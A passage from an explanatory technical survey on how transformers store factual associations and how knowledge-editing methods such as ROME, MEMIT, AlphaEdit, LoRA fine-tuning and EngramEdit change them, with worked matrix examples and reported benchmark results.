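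According to the margin formula, raising the guaranteed margin from zero to 0.5 takes roughly four times as many weights for the same facts, and raising it to 0.9 takes roughly 100 times as many. For a fixed margin, the number of weights therefore still grows as F log F, but the constant factor can be large.

Several of the same researchers had found this tension between capacity and usability earlier, in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). They built layers that turn each key into a compressed version of its value and then expand it with a final matrix. They also showed that the value itself is not always the best vector to output. Suppose the right answer has the value (1, 0) and a wrong answer has the value (2, 0). Outputting (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and 2, so the wrong answer wins, while outputting (−1, 0) gives them scores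 of −1 and −2, so the right answer wins. The researchers also derived a measure of how easily a set of values can be told apart, which predicted the required size of both constructed and trained layers with an R² above 97%.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti published the first construction of this kind in 2024, in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. It also uses random neurons to raise chance overlaps between keys to a higher power, which shrinks the overlaps. Garcia and colleagues compared it with their own best construction and with layers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error. The table gives the number of parameters each needed to store the same number of facts.

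| Setting | 2024 construction, compared with the best Hebbian one | Best Hebbian construction, compared with a trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer alone | 10 to 104 times as many | about 6 to 10 times as many |
| Inside a one-layer transformer | about 15 to 63 times as many | at most 3 times as many |

The gap between constructed and trained layers is therefore now fairly small, especially inside a transformer. But this comparison uses a refined construction that fits every matrix to the particular keys and values by least squares. The proofs describe a simpler version with random neurons, which is less efficient. Garcia and colleagues also worked only with one-layer transformers, in which they could edit facts by swapping in a new MLP layer.

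### Attention, MLP or embeddings

Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can store all the facts for a recall task in either its attention weights or its MLP weights. In this task, each input contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the network must give the answer. No answer belongs to more than one relation. For example, no answer is both a capital and a president.

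To store facts in attention, the network converts "France" into the sum of all the answers about France, such as its capital and its president, and "capital" into the sum of all the capitals. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it scores about 2, while every other answer in either sum scores about 1. This works if the vectors are long enough to hold that many answers at once.

When the MLP layer stores the facts, attention only has to find the subject and relation tokens and pass on the sum of their embeddings. The MLP layer then uses each sum as the key for one answer. In this design, the number of MLP weights must grow almost in proportion to the number of facts. Both designs need enough attention weights to separate the subject and relation from the irrelevant tokens.

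Nichani and colleagues trained networks of many shapes, with each relation limited to eight possible answers, and the networks behaved as the proofs suggest. The largest table a network could learn to 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters, whatever its shape. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, a network with fewer MLP weights could still reach nearly 100% accuracy if it had more attention weights.

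Embeddings can also store facts, as in the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained. They froze the MLP layer and gave the subjects new embeddings that contained different facts. The network answered correctly without further training, so the MLP layer had stored a way of selecting answers rather than the facts themselves. Storing facts this way takes fewer MLP weights but about as many parameters in total, because the embeddings have to hold the facts.

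*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that transformers divide the work differently when they store whole sequences of tokens. Attention passes on information that identifies the sequence. A key-value memory in the MLP layers uses this information to find the matching stored sequence, then retrieves the next token. This specialisation develops gradually during training.

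### Which part of a fact a network learns first

Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a simplified transformer learns facts. They removed the MLP layer and the nonlinear step in attention, and gave every token an embedding orthogonal to all the others. If there are many more subjects than relations, this model first learns which answers fit each relation, and only later learns the answer for each subject. In between, during what they call the hallucination stage, it answers a question about the capital of France with the name of a random capital.

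In one run with 16 subjects, four relations and eight possible answers per relation, the model began by guessing among all the answers. Its loss then levelled off at the value expected from guessing among only the eight answers that fit the relation, and finally fell towards zero. The model learns relations first because each relation appears in one in four training examples here, while each subject appears in only one in 16.

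The order of learning also depends on the training method. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, analysed nearly the same model with idealised versions of three methods. Under plain gradient descent, the ratio of the time needed for subjects to that for relations grows with √(S/R), where S and R are the numbers of subjects and relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, it was about 2. Under Muon, a newer method that evens out the strength of an update across directions, both took about the same time. Under a version of Adam, the result depended on the embeddings, and some reversed the order.

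These analyses use orthogonal embeddings, so they leave out superposition. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studies the harder case where embeddings overlap and the network is trained on a limited number of examples.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found the same order with more realistic training. They trained a transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters (excluding embeddings) on invented biographies. The biographies described six attributes of each person, such as birthplace and employer, in varied sentences. To measure knowledge rather than memory for wording, they tested the network on each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person.

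The network quickly learned how common each answer was, for example how often each city occurred as a birthplace. Its performance then plateaued at the level achievable from these frequencies alone, before it began to learn facts about particular people. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The pattern persisted when Zucchet and colleagues changed the learning rate, the size of the network and the type of layer that moves information between positions. They used a variant of Adam, for which the theory of Li and colleagues allows either order, so the theory did not guarantee this agreement.

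Zucchet and colleagues also studied the plateau by saving one network's attention patterns at different points in its training and imposing them on a new network as it learned. With patterns from after the plateau, the new network learned without a plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained network, because they gave more weight to the words that indicate the attribute than to the person's name. The network probably cannot store facts about people efficiently until attention connects each answer to the right name.

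Making some people appear more often than others in training shortened the plateau, as did starting with a small group and adding the rest later. But if the imbalance lasted throughout training, the network took longer to learn facts about the rare people. Once the network had learned facts about individuals, it began to give overconfident wrong answers about people it had not been trained on. This differs from the hallucination stage described by Nichani and colleagues, in which the model spreads its probability over all the answers that fit the relation.

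Recall in large models also follows an order, but across the layers of a single forward pass rather than over the course of training. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four pretrained models and found that information about the relation began to control the answer 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the subject did. The subject information was available early at the subject's own position, but attention had not yet moved it to the end of the prompt.

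### Setting the weights by hand

A stricter test of understanding is to write down weights that store facts as well as trained ones do. Researchers posed this as a challenge in 2026. The task uses three-token sequences in which two input tokens determine one output token, and the pairings are random. Entrants may calculate the weights with any procedure except gradient descent or another general-purpose optimiser.

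The researchers trained one-layer transformers with every combination of components to find out which ones mattered. Adding an MLP layer allowed the network to learn 60% to 373% more facts, a larger effect than any other change. Attention contributed little. In most variants, adding a separate embedding for each of the two positions worked better than attention. Learned attention even did worse than fixed, equal attention. This must be a training problem, since learned attention can represent everything that equal attention can. However, the inputs contained no irrelevant tokens, and filtering out such tokens is the main function of attention in the task of Nichani and colleagues.

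The researchers' own entry assigns each answer a set of neurons, and the sets overlap. They choose the input weights so that when an answer is right, all of its neurons are inactive and as many other neurons as possible are active. Each active neuron lowers the score of every answer whose set includes it. The right answer scores exactly zero, and a wrong answer scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is active. Errors occur when all of a wrong answer's neurons are inactive too.

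When 90% accuracy was required, the number of facts these hand-set weights could store grew with network size almost as fast as in trained networks, but was about 9.7 times lower. When 100% accuracy was required, the gap widened with size and reached about 27-fold in one comparison. A hybrid with hand-set input weights and trained output weights stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than a fully trained network at either accuracy level. Because training the output weights alone closes much of the gap, part of the shortfall comes from the hand-set output weights. The rest comes from the input weights, which determine what the neurons respond to. In preliminary tests, an adaptation of Dugan and colleagues' construction did better than both the hand-set and hybrid versions, but fell well short of trained networks.

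Researchers can now explain why capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but they cannot yet explain the weights that training finds. A network with hand-set weights might have the right capacity and still work differently from a trained one. The hand-set networks represent an answer by a pattern of silent neurons, while the trained ones seem to use patterns of active neurons. Hand-set weights can also store every possible fact without error if the layer has one more neuron than there are input tokens, but that design activates only two neurons for each fact, which looks nothing like what training produces.

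## Editing methods and what each does to the weights

Most editing methods add a matrix Δ to a weight matrix W that already stores many facts. The edited matrix, W + Δ, has to return a new value for one key and should return nearly the old values for all other keys. The methods differ in how they choose Δ, and an example with two stored facts is enough to show why the choice matters.

### One edit on the two-key matrix

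The small memory used earlier pairs the key k₁ = (1, 0) with the answer A = (1, 0), and the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with the answer B = (0, 1). Its matrix W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the answer for k₁ should change from A to D = (0, −1).

Looking up k₁ currently gives (1, 0.6), so the edit has to add the difference

r = D − Wk₁ = (−1, −1.6)

The simplest way is to add the outer product of r and the key, divided by the key's squared length:

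Δ = r k₁ᵀ / (k₁·k₁)

The edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0.8), and k₁ now returns exactly D. But k₂ now returns (0, 0.04), which lowers the score of its correct answer, B, from 1.0 to 0.04. B still scores highest, because A scores 0 and D scores −0.04, but the decoding margin has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04.

If the keys are more alike, the edit destroys the second fact. With k₂ = (0.8, 0.6), the original matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and gives the correct answer for both keys. After the same kind of edit, k₂ returns (0, −0.44). D now scores 0.44 and B scores −0.44, so the memory gives the new answer, D, for k₂ as well, though the edit was meant to change only the first fact.

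### Fine-tuning at full and low rank

Fine-tuning makes much the same change in small steps. For one key and one matrix, each step adds the outer product of an error vector and the key. If the loss is the squared distance from D, the steps add up to exactly the plain update above. In a transformer, Δ is more complicated because each token of the prompt has its own key and training usually changes several matrices.

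Mixing facts to keep into the training data limits the damage. These facts have almost no effect on the first step, since the network already gets them right. As the edit disturbs them, their errors grow, and later steps correct those errors. In the two-key example, training on both the new fact and the old output for k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) ends at the matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (−1, 2), the only one that returns D for k₁ and leaves the output for k₂ unchanged. However, someone has to supply the facts to keep, and for a large language model only a sample is available.

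Full-rank fine-tuning can change every weight in the matrix independently. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

Δ = GH

G has d rows and s columns, and H has s rows and d columns. With d = 256 and s = 8, training adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of 65,536. The update has rank at most s, so it responds to at most s independent directions in the keys.

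A low-rank edit can still change other facts. The plain update has rank one and can flip the second answer. The update that preserves the second fact also has rank one, but it points in a different direction. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion weights, using prompts for the new facts only. Before editing, the model passed 86.8% of the tests on neighbouring subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this to 43.8%, and a variant of LoRA, a low-rank method, reduced it to 51.1%. Fewer edits also succeeded with the LoRA variant, 61.1% compared with 94.9% for fine-tuning.

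*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes two early attempts to learn good updates. In 2019, Sinitsin and colleagues proposed a training objective that makes a model easier to edit by gradient descent. MEND, from 2021, trains a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight update. When Meng and colleagues tested MEND on GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 99.1%, but generalisation was 65.4% and the success rate on neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1% to 37.9%. The methods described next calculate the update from a formula.

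### ROME: one fact, one rank-one update

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) alongside their experiments on where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. ROME treats the second matrix of one middle MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The key is the list of that layer's neuron outputs, and the value is the vector the layer adds at that position. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key, k\*. ROME runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the neuron outputs at the last token of the name.
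2. Find the value, v\*. With all weights fixed, gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change the matrix so that k\* returns v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

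The third step is a least-squares problem with a constraint. Write the stored keys as the columns of a matrix K, and let r = v\* − Wk\* be the change that the edited key needs. ROME looks for the Δ that satisfies Δk\* = r and makes the total squared change in the stored outputs, ‖ΔK‖², as small as possible. This total depends on the stored keys only through

C = KKᵀ = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ

C is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting the mean. It measures how strongly the keys point in each direction and which of their entries tend to be large together.

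At the minimum, the derivative of ½‖ΔK‖² must equal a multiple of the derivative of the constraint. This gives

ΔC = u k\*ᵀ

where u is an unknown vector. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives Δ = u(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, and the constraint Δk\* = r then fixes u. The result is ROME's update:

Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Meng and colleagues start from a slightly different problem, in which W is already the least-squares fit to its stored values. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states ROME's goal as keeping the current outputs, as in the derivation above. This leads to the same formula without assuming that training found a least-squares fit.

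For the two original keys, C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75). The dot product of this vector with k₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the update does not change the output for the second key. The edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (−1, 2).

| Matrix | Scores of A, B and D for k₁ | Scores of A, B and D for k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1.00, 0.60, −0.60 | 0.60, 1.00, −1.00 |
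| After the plain update | 0.00, −1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.04, −0.04 |
| After ROME's update with the true C | 0.00, −1.00, 1.00 | 0.60, 1.00, −1.00 |

Fine-tuning on both facts reaches the same matrix, but ROME needs only the keys, not the second fact's answer. Meng and colleagues estimated C from the neuron outputs on a sample of Wikipedia text. On GPT-2 XL, ROME achieved 100% efficacy and 96.4% generalisation, and the success rate on neighbouring subjects fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%.

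### How far a single edit reaches

Multiplying ROME's Δ by any other key k gives the change in that key's output:

Δk = r × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

An edit changes another key's output by the size of the edit times the overlap between the two keys, divided by the edited key's overlap with itself. Both overlaps are measured using the inverse covariance C⁻¹. The plain update follows the same rule without C⁻¹. In the first example, the plain overlap is 0.6, so the second key's output changes by 0.6r = (−0.6, −0.96) and the score of B falls by 0.96. A fact is still decoded correctly if the change favours a wrong answer by less than the fact's decoding margin.

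The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions that many keys share, so it helps most when keys point in similar directions, as they do in language models. If there are many keys and they point evenly in all directions, the covariance C is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and ROME's update is almost the same as the plain one. Two random keys with 256 entries typically overlap by about 6%.

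C cannot protect other facts about the edited subject. ROME takes its key at the last token of the subject's name. In "Mary works at" and "Mary was born in", the relation comes after the name, so both prompts produce the same key. Their overlap is 1, and the edit adds all of r to the layer's output in both cases. Whether editing Mary's employer also changes the model's answer about her birthplace therefore depends on v\* and on how later layers process it. The loss that ROME uses to choose v\* penalizes changes only to the predictions after "Mary is a".

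### MEMIT: many facts at once

Repeating ROME for a long list of facts creates a problem, because each new update can disturb the facts written before it. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for the whole list together. Let the columns of E be the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of R the changes their outputs need. MEMIT minimises the sum of two squared errors:

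λ × (average squared change in the old outputs) + ‖ΔE − R‖²

The number λ sets how much the old outputs count. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(C₀ + EEᵀ) = REᵀ, and therefore

Δ = REᵀ(C₀ + EEᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary inputs. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value of λ. The rank of Δ can be as high as the number of edited facts.

Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not insist that the new value come out exactly. For a single fact, its formula becomes

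Δ = r (C₀⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (1 + s), where s = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*

This update points in the same direction as ROME's but makes only s/(1 + s) of the required change. If C₀ equals the covariance of the two example keys, s is 1 and k₁ moves halfway, to (0.5, −0.2). A then scores 0.5 and D scores 0.2, so the edit fails. With a C₀ one tenth as large, s is 10, the edit makes 91% of the change, and D scores highest, at 0.85. Both edits leave the second fact intact because they point in the same direction as ROME's. With more facts in the memory, a smaller λ would make the edit stronger but also disturb the other facts more.

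MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, to keep the change to each matrix small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that should appear after layer 8 to produce the new answer. It then adds about a sixth of the missing change at layer 3, runs the model again, adds a fifth of what is still missing at layer 4, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. When Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J 10,000 new facts, MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time.

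### AlphaEdit: no change along protected directions

MEMIT balances damage to old facts against success on new ones. The method in *AlphaEdit* (2024) is designed to prevent this damage, at least for a chosen set of keys. Let K now contain the keys to protect. Their outputs stay exactly the same if ΔK = 0, which requires every row of Δ to be orthogonal to every protected key. The directions that satisfy this condition form the null space.

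To find it, AlphaEdit splits KKᵀ into eigenvectors, which are mutually orthogonal directions. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how much of the protected keys lies along it. AlphaEdit takes the directions with eigenvalues close to zero as the columns of a matrix U₀ and forms the projector

P = U₀U₀ᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P removes everything outside these free directions, so a protected key becomes zero or nearly zero. An update of the form ΔP therefore has no effect on it, however large Δ is.

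The method changes MEMIT's problem in three ways. It replaces Δ with ΔP, drops the term for old facts, and adds a penalty λ‖ΔP‖² to keep the update small. When edits come in several rounds, another term penalises changes to the facts edited earlier, whose keys form the matrix Eₚ. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the resulting update:

Δ = REᵀP(EₚEₚᵀP + EEᵀP + λI)⁻¹

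I is the identity matrix. For a single fact in the first round, this simplifies to

Δ = r (Pk\*)ᵀ / (q + λ), where q = k\*ᵀPk\*

The edit makes q/(q + λ) of the required change, where q is the squared length of the part of the edited key that lies in the free directions. If the protected key is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then q is 0.64. With λ = 0.1, the edit to k₁ makes 86% of the change, and as λ approaches zero the result approaches ROME's matrix. But if the overlap between the two keys were 0.99, q would be 0.02 and the edit would make 17% of the change. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also describes how projection can make an edit less effective when its key lies largely in directions that existing keys already occupy.

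The guarantee also depends on which directions count as occupied. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats those below a threshold as zero. A lower threshold protects more directions and leaves less room for the edit. The projection, the penalty or the threshold could explain why AlphaEdit preserves old facts, so good preservation alone doesn't show that the projection is responsible. *FisherEdit* (2026) therefore varies the three separately.

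Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes P once, from a fixed sample of knowledge, so its guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample. They reproduced the method's main results, including 99.3% efficacy after 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. In the same test, the success rate on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%.

### Why exact protection runs out

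A nonzero update Δ can leave the outputs for a set of protected keys exactly unchanged only if those keys don't span the whole key space. If keys have d entries, any d linearly independent keys span the space. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so Δ must be zero to preserve all their outputs. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so protecting 6,400 independent keys exactly would leave no possible edit to that layer's output weights.

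A third key is enough to show the problem in two dimensions. ROME kept the output for k₂ unchanged by writing the edit along the direction (1, −0.75). The key k₃ = (0.8, −0.6) lies in that direction. If the memory also stored a fact under k₃, the edit would change that fact's output by 1.25r, compared with r for the edited fact. Including k₃ in C reduces this change, but C⁻¹k₁ then becomes (0.5, 0), which points in the same direction as k₁, so ROME's update is the plain update again. It changes the output for k₂ by 0.6r and the output for k₃ by 0.8r.

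No exact edit can do better overall. ROME's formula implies that the squared changes to all the other stored outputs add up to

|r|² × (1/h − 1), where h = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

C here includes the edited key. In the example with three keys, h is 0.5 and the total disturbance is |r|², which matches 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If n stored keys span the space, their values of h add up to d, so the average is d/n. With d independent keys, every h is 1 and an edit disturbs nothing else. With ten times as many keys as dimensions, a typical h is 0.1 and the total disturbance is 9|r|². Spread over thousands of facts, this changes each one only slightly, but that can be enough to flip facts with small margins.

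Protecting several kinds of knowledge uses up the space faster. Liang and colleagues studied edits across different domains, such as facts in several languages and safety-related behaviour. Suppose keys have ten entries, one domain's keys span six directions, and another's span seven. Separately they leave four and three directions free, but together they may leave none. Liang and colleagues measure this loss with a Conflict Index:

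1 − (free directions shared by both domains) / (free directions in the more crowded domain)

An index of 0 means that protecting the second domain takes up no further room, and an index of 1 means that no room is left. The Mu-Edit method uses the index to place compatible domains next to each other in the editing order. By default, it protects only the two preceding domains. If two domains conflict too strongly, it also drops the weakest directions of one of them from the protected set. This makes room for the new facts by giving up exact protection for some of the old ones.

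### Replacing the memory

Someone who knows every fact in a memory can build a new memory instead of patching the old one, a method Garcia and colleagues call MLP swapping. They trained an MLP layer to store who wrote each of 16,384 books, froze it, and trained a one-layer transformer around it to complete sentences such as "The author of 1984 is". To edit the facts, they trained a new MLP layer on the complete revised list and swapped it in without adjusting the rest of the transformer.

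They compared this with the three formula-based methods, changing the author for 2%, 5% or 10% of the books. The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, so a low result on any one lowers it.

| Method | Score, 2% edited | Score, 5% edited | Score, 10% edited | Efficacy, 10% edited | Specificity, 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
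| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.550 | 0.482 | 0.766 |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.834 | 0.001 |

Each method's failure is consistent with its formula. ROME writes each new fact exactly, but after 1,638 separate updates almost none of the other facts remain. MEMIT, at the setting that gave its best overall score, protects the old facts so strongly that it writes almost nothing new. AlphaEdit does better, but it has little free space to work with because the keys have only 512 entries, one for each neuron in the memory, and 14,746 facts have to stay the same. In a second experiment, Garcia and colleagues used a constructed memory with 1,024 neurons, and the best of the three patching methods scored 0.847 with 10% of the facts edited. The extra neurons probably helped, but the memory was also built differently.

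Swapping had two large advantages in this comparison. It used the full list of facts, whereas MEMIT, for example, receives only the new facts and statistics about the old keys. It also retrained the whole memory for up to 10,000 passes through the list, so it was closer to retraining one part of a network than to a quick edit.

The transformer was also designed for swapping. Each book title and author name was a single token, and each author had one book. Garcia and colleagues removed the connections that normally carry a vector past the attention and MLP layers, and added a small separate component to handle the wording of the sentences. These choices put the facts in one known place. An ordinary language model spreads its facts over many layers, mixed with everything else it has learned, so there is no single part to replace.

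Even in this favourable setting, the new memory has to return vectors that the rest of the network can use. Garcia and colleagues trained their replacement memory to reproduce each author's full embedding. Another MLP of the same size was trained only to rank the right author first. It got every fact right on its own, but the transformer was only about 90% accurate with that MLP inserted.

### Editing a lookup memory in a large model

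Some recent large models have a separate memory that is easier to edit. LongCat-Flash-Lite keeps 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion weights in a table of embeddings for n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. At each position, the model looks up the embeddings for the last two, three and four tokens and averages them with the ordinary token embedding. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have similar memories.

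Cai and colleagues developed EngramEdit to change facts by editing only this table. The model first generates four rephrasings of the prompt. Gradient descent then finds one vector that produces the new answer when added to the memory's output at the last token of the subject's name, whichever wording the prompt uses. Finally, EngramEdit calculates how to change the n-gram embeddings so that together they supply this vector.

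For the last step, let M be a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each n-gram, with a 1 wherever the prompt contains the n-gram at the subject's last token. If the rows of Y are the changes that the prompts need, the changes to the embeddings are

U = (MᵀM + Λ)⁻¹MᵀY

This is MEMIT's formula with rows and columns swapped and Λ in place of C₀. Λ lists a penalty for each n-gram. Penalties are higher for short and common n-grams, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them.

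This method differs from MEMIT mainly in its keys, which are lists of zeros and ones. The keys of two prompts that share no n-grams have an overlap of exactly zero, so there is no cross-talk between them in the lookup. This also makes an edit more likely to miss a rephrasing. "Employer of Alex" and "Alex's employer" produce different n-grams at "Alex", so an edit to one set may not reach the other. About 2% of the rephrasings in the tests contained none of the n-grams edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures to generalise.

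Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the set of invented changes to facts on which ROME was first tested. Their tests, like ROME's, compare only the old and new answers.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer's MLP weights | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning the lookup memory | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
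| Fine-tuning the lookup memory, with rephrasings | 99.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Plain fine-tuning of the lookup memory preserved the neighbouring facts as well as EngramEdit did, so on this test the high specificity seems to come mainly from where the edit is made. The rephrasings explain most of the gain in generalisation, and EngramEdit's joint calculation adds about six points. The calculation mattered more on zsRE, where EngramEdit reached 97.3% efficacy, compared with 67.2% for fine-tuning the same memory with the same rephrasings.

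The comparison omits AlphaEdit because its formula applies to a single MLP matrix, while LongCat-Flash-Lite divides its MLP layers into many alternative parts, called experts. The closest substitute is MoEEdit, which uses null-space projection for each expert.

EngramEdit also stores each n-gram's change separately from the original table, so an experimenter can disable individual changes. When Cai and colleagues disabled the changes for one fact, the model on average preferred the old answer again. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen changes had no effect on the fact.

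Unlike MLP swapping, EngramEdit works on a pretrained language model and does not need a list of everything the model knows. But it requires a model with an n-gram memory, and Cai and colleagues tested it on only one such model.

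## Editing a transformer trained on a table of random facts

A formula gives the exact effect of an edit to a single matrix on every stored pair, but in a transformer the effect also depends on all the later layers, so researchers have to measure it. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a small transformer on a table of invented facts, changed some of them in several ways, and measured how much of the rest the model still recalled after each edit.

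### The network and its sentences

The network has the same design as EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M*, a small language model built for research, with six blocks and vectors of 256 numbers. In the original model, about 25.8 million of the 30.5 million weights are embeddings for a vocabulary that covers English text, and the other 4.7 million are in the blocks. Iofinova and Alistarh replaced this vocabulary with an artificial one and started from random weights.

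In the new vocabulary, nearly every token is a four-digit number. Usually, a subject or object is two tokens long and a relation is one. Subjects share no tokens with objects or relations, but they share tokens with each other because there are only 10,000 four-digit numbers for 120,000 subjects. Subjects with a token in common are likely to have similar keys, which makes it harder to edit one without disturbing the other.

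Each sentence states one fact, always in the order subject, relation, object, with a few filler tokens in between. Iofinova and Alistarh compare the pattern to "Speaking of the man Alexander, he currently works at Microsoft". They shuffled the sentences, so the facts about any one subject are scattered through the training text.

They then looked for the number of subjects at which the network could learn nearly all of the table in 460 passes through the data. With 120,000 subjects, the network reached 95.4% accuracy, and 1,000 passes raised this to 98%. A network this full probably has small decoding margins for many of its facts, so an edit may do more harm than it would in a network with spare capacity.

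### Three tables

Iofinova and Alistarh trained networks on three tables, two of which contain a regularity.

| Table | Structure | Subjects | Accuracy before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent facts | Six relations, each with 400 possible objects chosen at random | 120,000 | 95% |
| Correlated relations | The first two relations have two possible objects each and always agree; the other four are random, with 400 possible objects | 170,000 | 98% |
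| Nested relations | Six random relations, but each object also has a fact of its own, with 40 possible answers | about 80,000 | 97% |

In the nested table, each fact about a subject implies another. If Mary works at Acme Corp and Acme Corp is located in Springfield, then Mary lives in Springfield. The training text states all three facts.

### Four edits

- One fact: a random fact that the network gets right is given a new random object.
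- Ten alike: ten subjects that share an object for the same relation all change to the same new object.
- Ten different: ten subjects with different objects for the same relation change to ten different new objects.
- A whole relation: every subject gets the same object for the first relation. Iofinova and Alistarh call this forgetting, because the answer no longer contains any information about the subject.

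They made these edits by fine-tuning, both at full rank and with LoRA at ranks from 32 to 128. To change one fact, they trained on 250 copies of the new fact, mixed with other facts that had the same object and should keep it, and with random facts from the rest of the table, in a ratio of 2:1:4. For ten edits, they combined ten such sets. They found that mixing in facts to keep was essential for preserving the rest of the table. To change a whole relation, they trained on the new answer for only 5% of the subjects, plus an equal number of facts from the other relations. They also tested ROME, but only on single facts.

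An edit counts as successful if the network ranks the new object's tokens above all others. This is stricter than the CounterFact tests, which compare only the old and new answers. Because the sentence pattern is fixed, edits can't be tested on rephrasings.

Each result is an average of three runs. Iofinova and Alistarh chose the learning rate and length of training separately for each experiment, after seeing the results of every setting they tried, so the figures show how each method performs when well tuned. Someone editing a large language model cannot measure all the damage, and so might choose worse settings. Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better, because tuning one of them more carefully could reverse the order.

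### Results on independent facts

Changing one fact, or ten facts in the same way, worked at rank 32 and left accuracy on other facts high. ROME failed to change the fact about 5% of the time. Its formula makes the edited layer return the chosen value, so the failures probably arise elsewhere, for example in the search for a value that makes the later layers produce the new answer. The 5% figure must come from more than three single edits, but Iofinova and Alistarh do not state how many, so its precision is unknown.

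Ten different edits succeeded only at rank 64 or higher. Raising the rank further lowered accuracy on the remaining facts, so the best choice was the lowest rank at which all ten edits succeeded.

Forgetting a relation did far more damage. Training on 5% of the subjects changed the answer for nearly all of them, but accuracy on the other five relations fell to 70–80%, depending on the rank. Those relations contain 600,000 facts, so the network lost roughly 90,000 to 150,000 of them. Rank 128 and full rank gave the best results.

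Iofinova and Alistarh found this surprising because a much smaller change would have been enough. The network could have kept everything it had stored and just learned to give the chosen object whenever the first relation appears. A rank-one update could add this rule to a linear memory whose keys contain a separate direction for each relation. Fine-tuning did not find such a solution, possibly because the training data included only about 1% of the facts to keep. Forgetting also took longer. In one set of LoRA experiments it ran for 4,500 steps, compared with 400 for smaller edits.

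Accuracy on the remaining facts is a good measure of widespread damage like this, but it can miss damage to a single subject. If an edit to one fact destroyed all five of the subject's other facts, accuracy over the whole table would fall by only 0.0007 percentage points. ROME is especially likely to cause such damage because all six facts about a subject share the key that it edits. A separate score for the edited subject's other facts would show whether ROME had changed them.

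### Rank and the size of an edit

In a linear memory, a rank-10 update is enough to make ten edits, so it is odd that rank 32 was too low for ten different edits. Lack of storage probably doesn't explain this. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA matrices on a frozen transformer with 2.2 million weights to memorise random sequences of tokens. After long training, the matrices stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-32 update to one 256-by-256 matrix could hold more than 30,000 bits, while ten objects, each chosen from 400, take about 86 bits.

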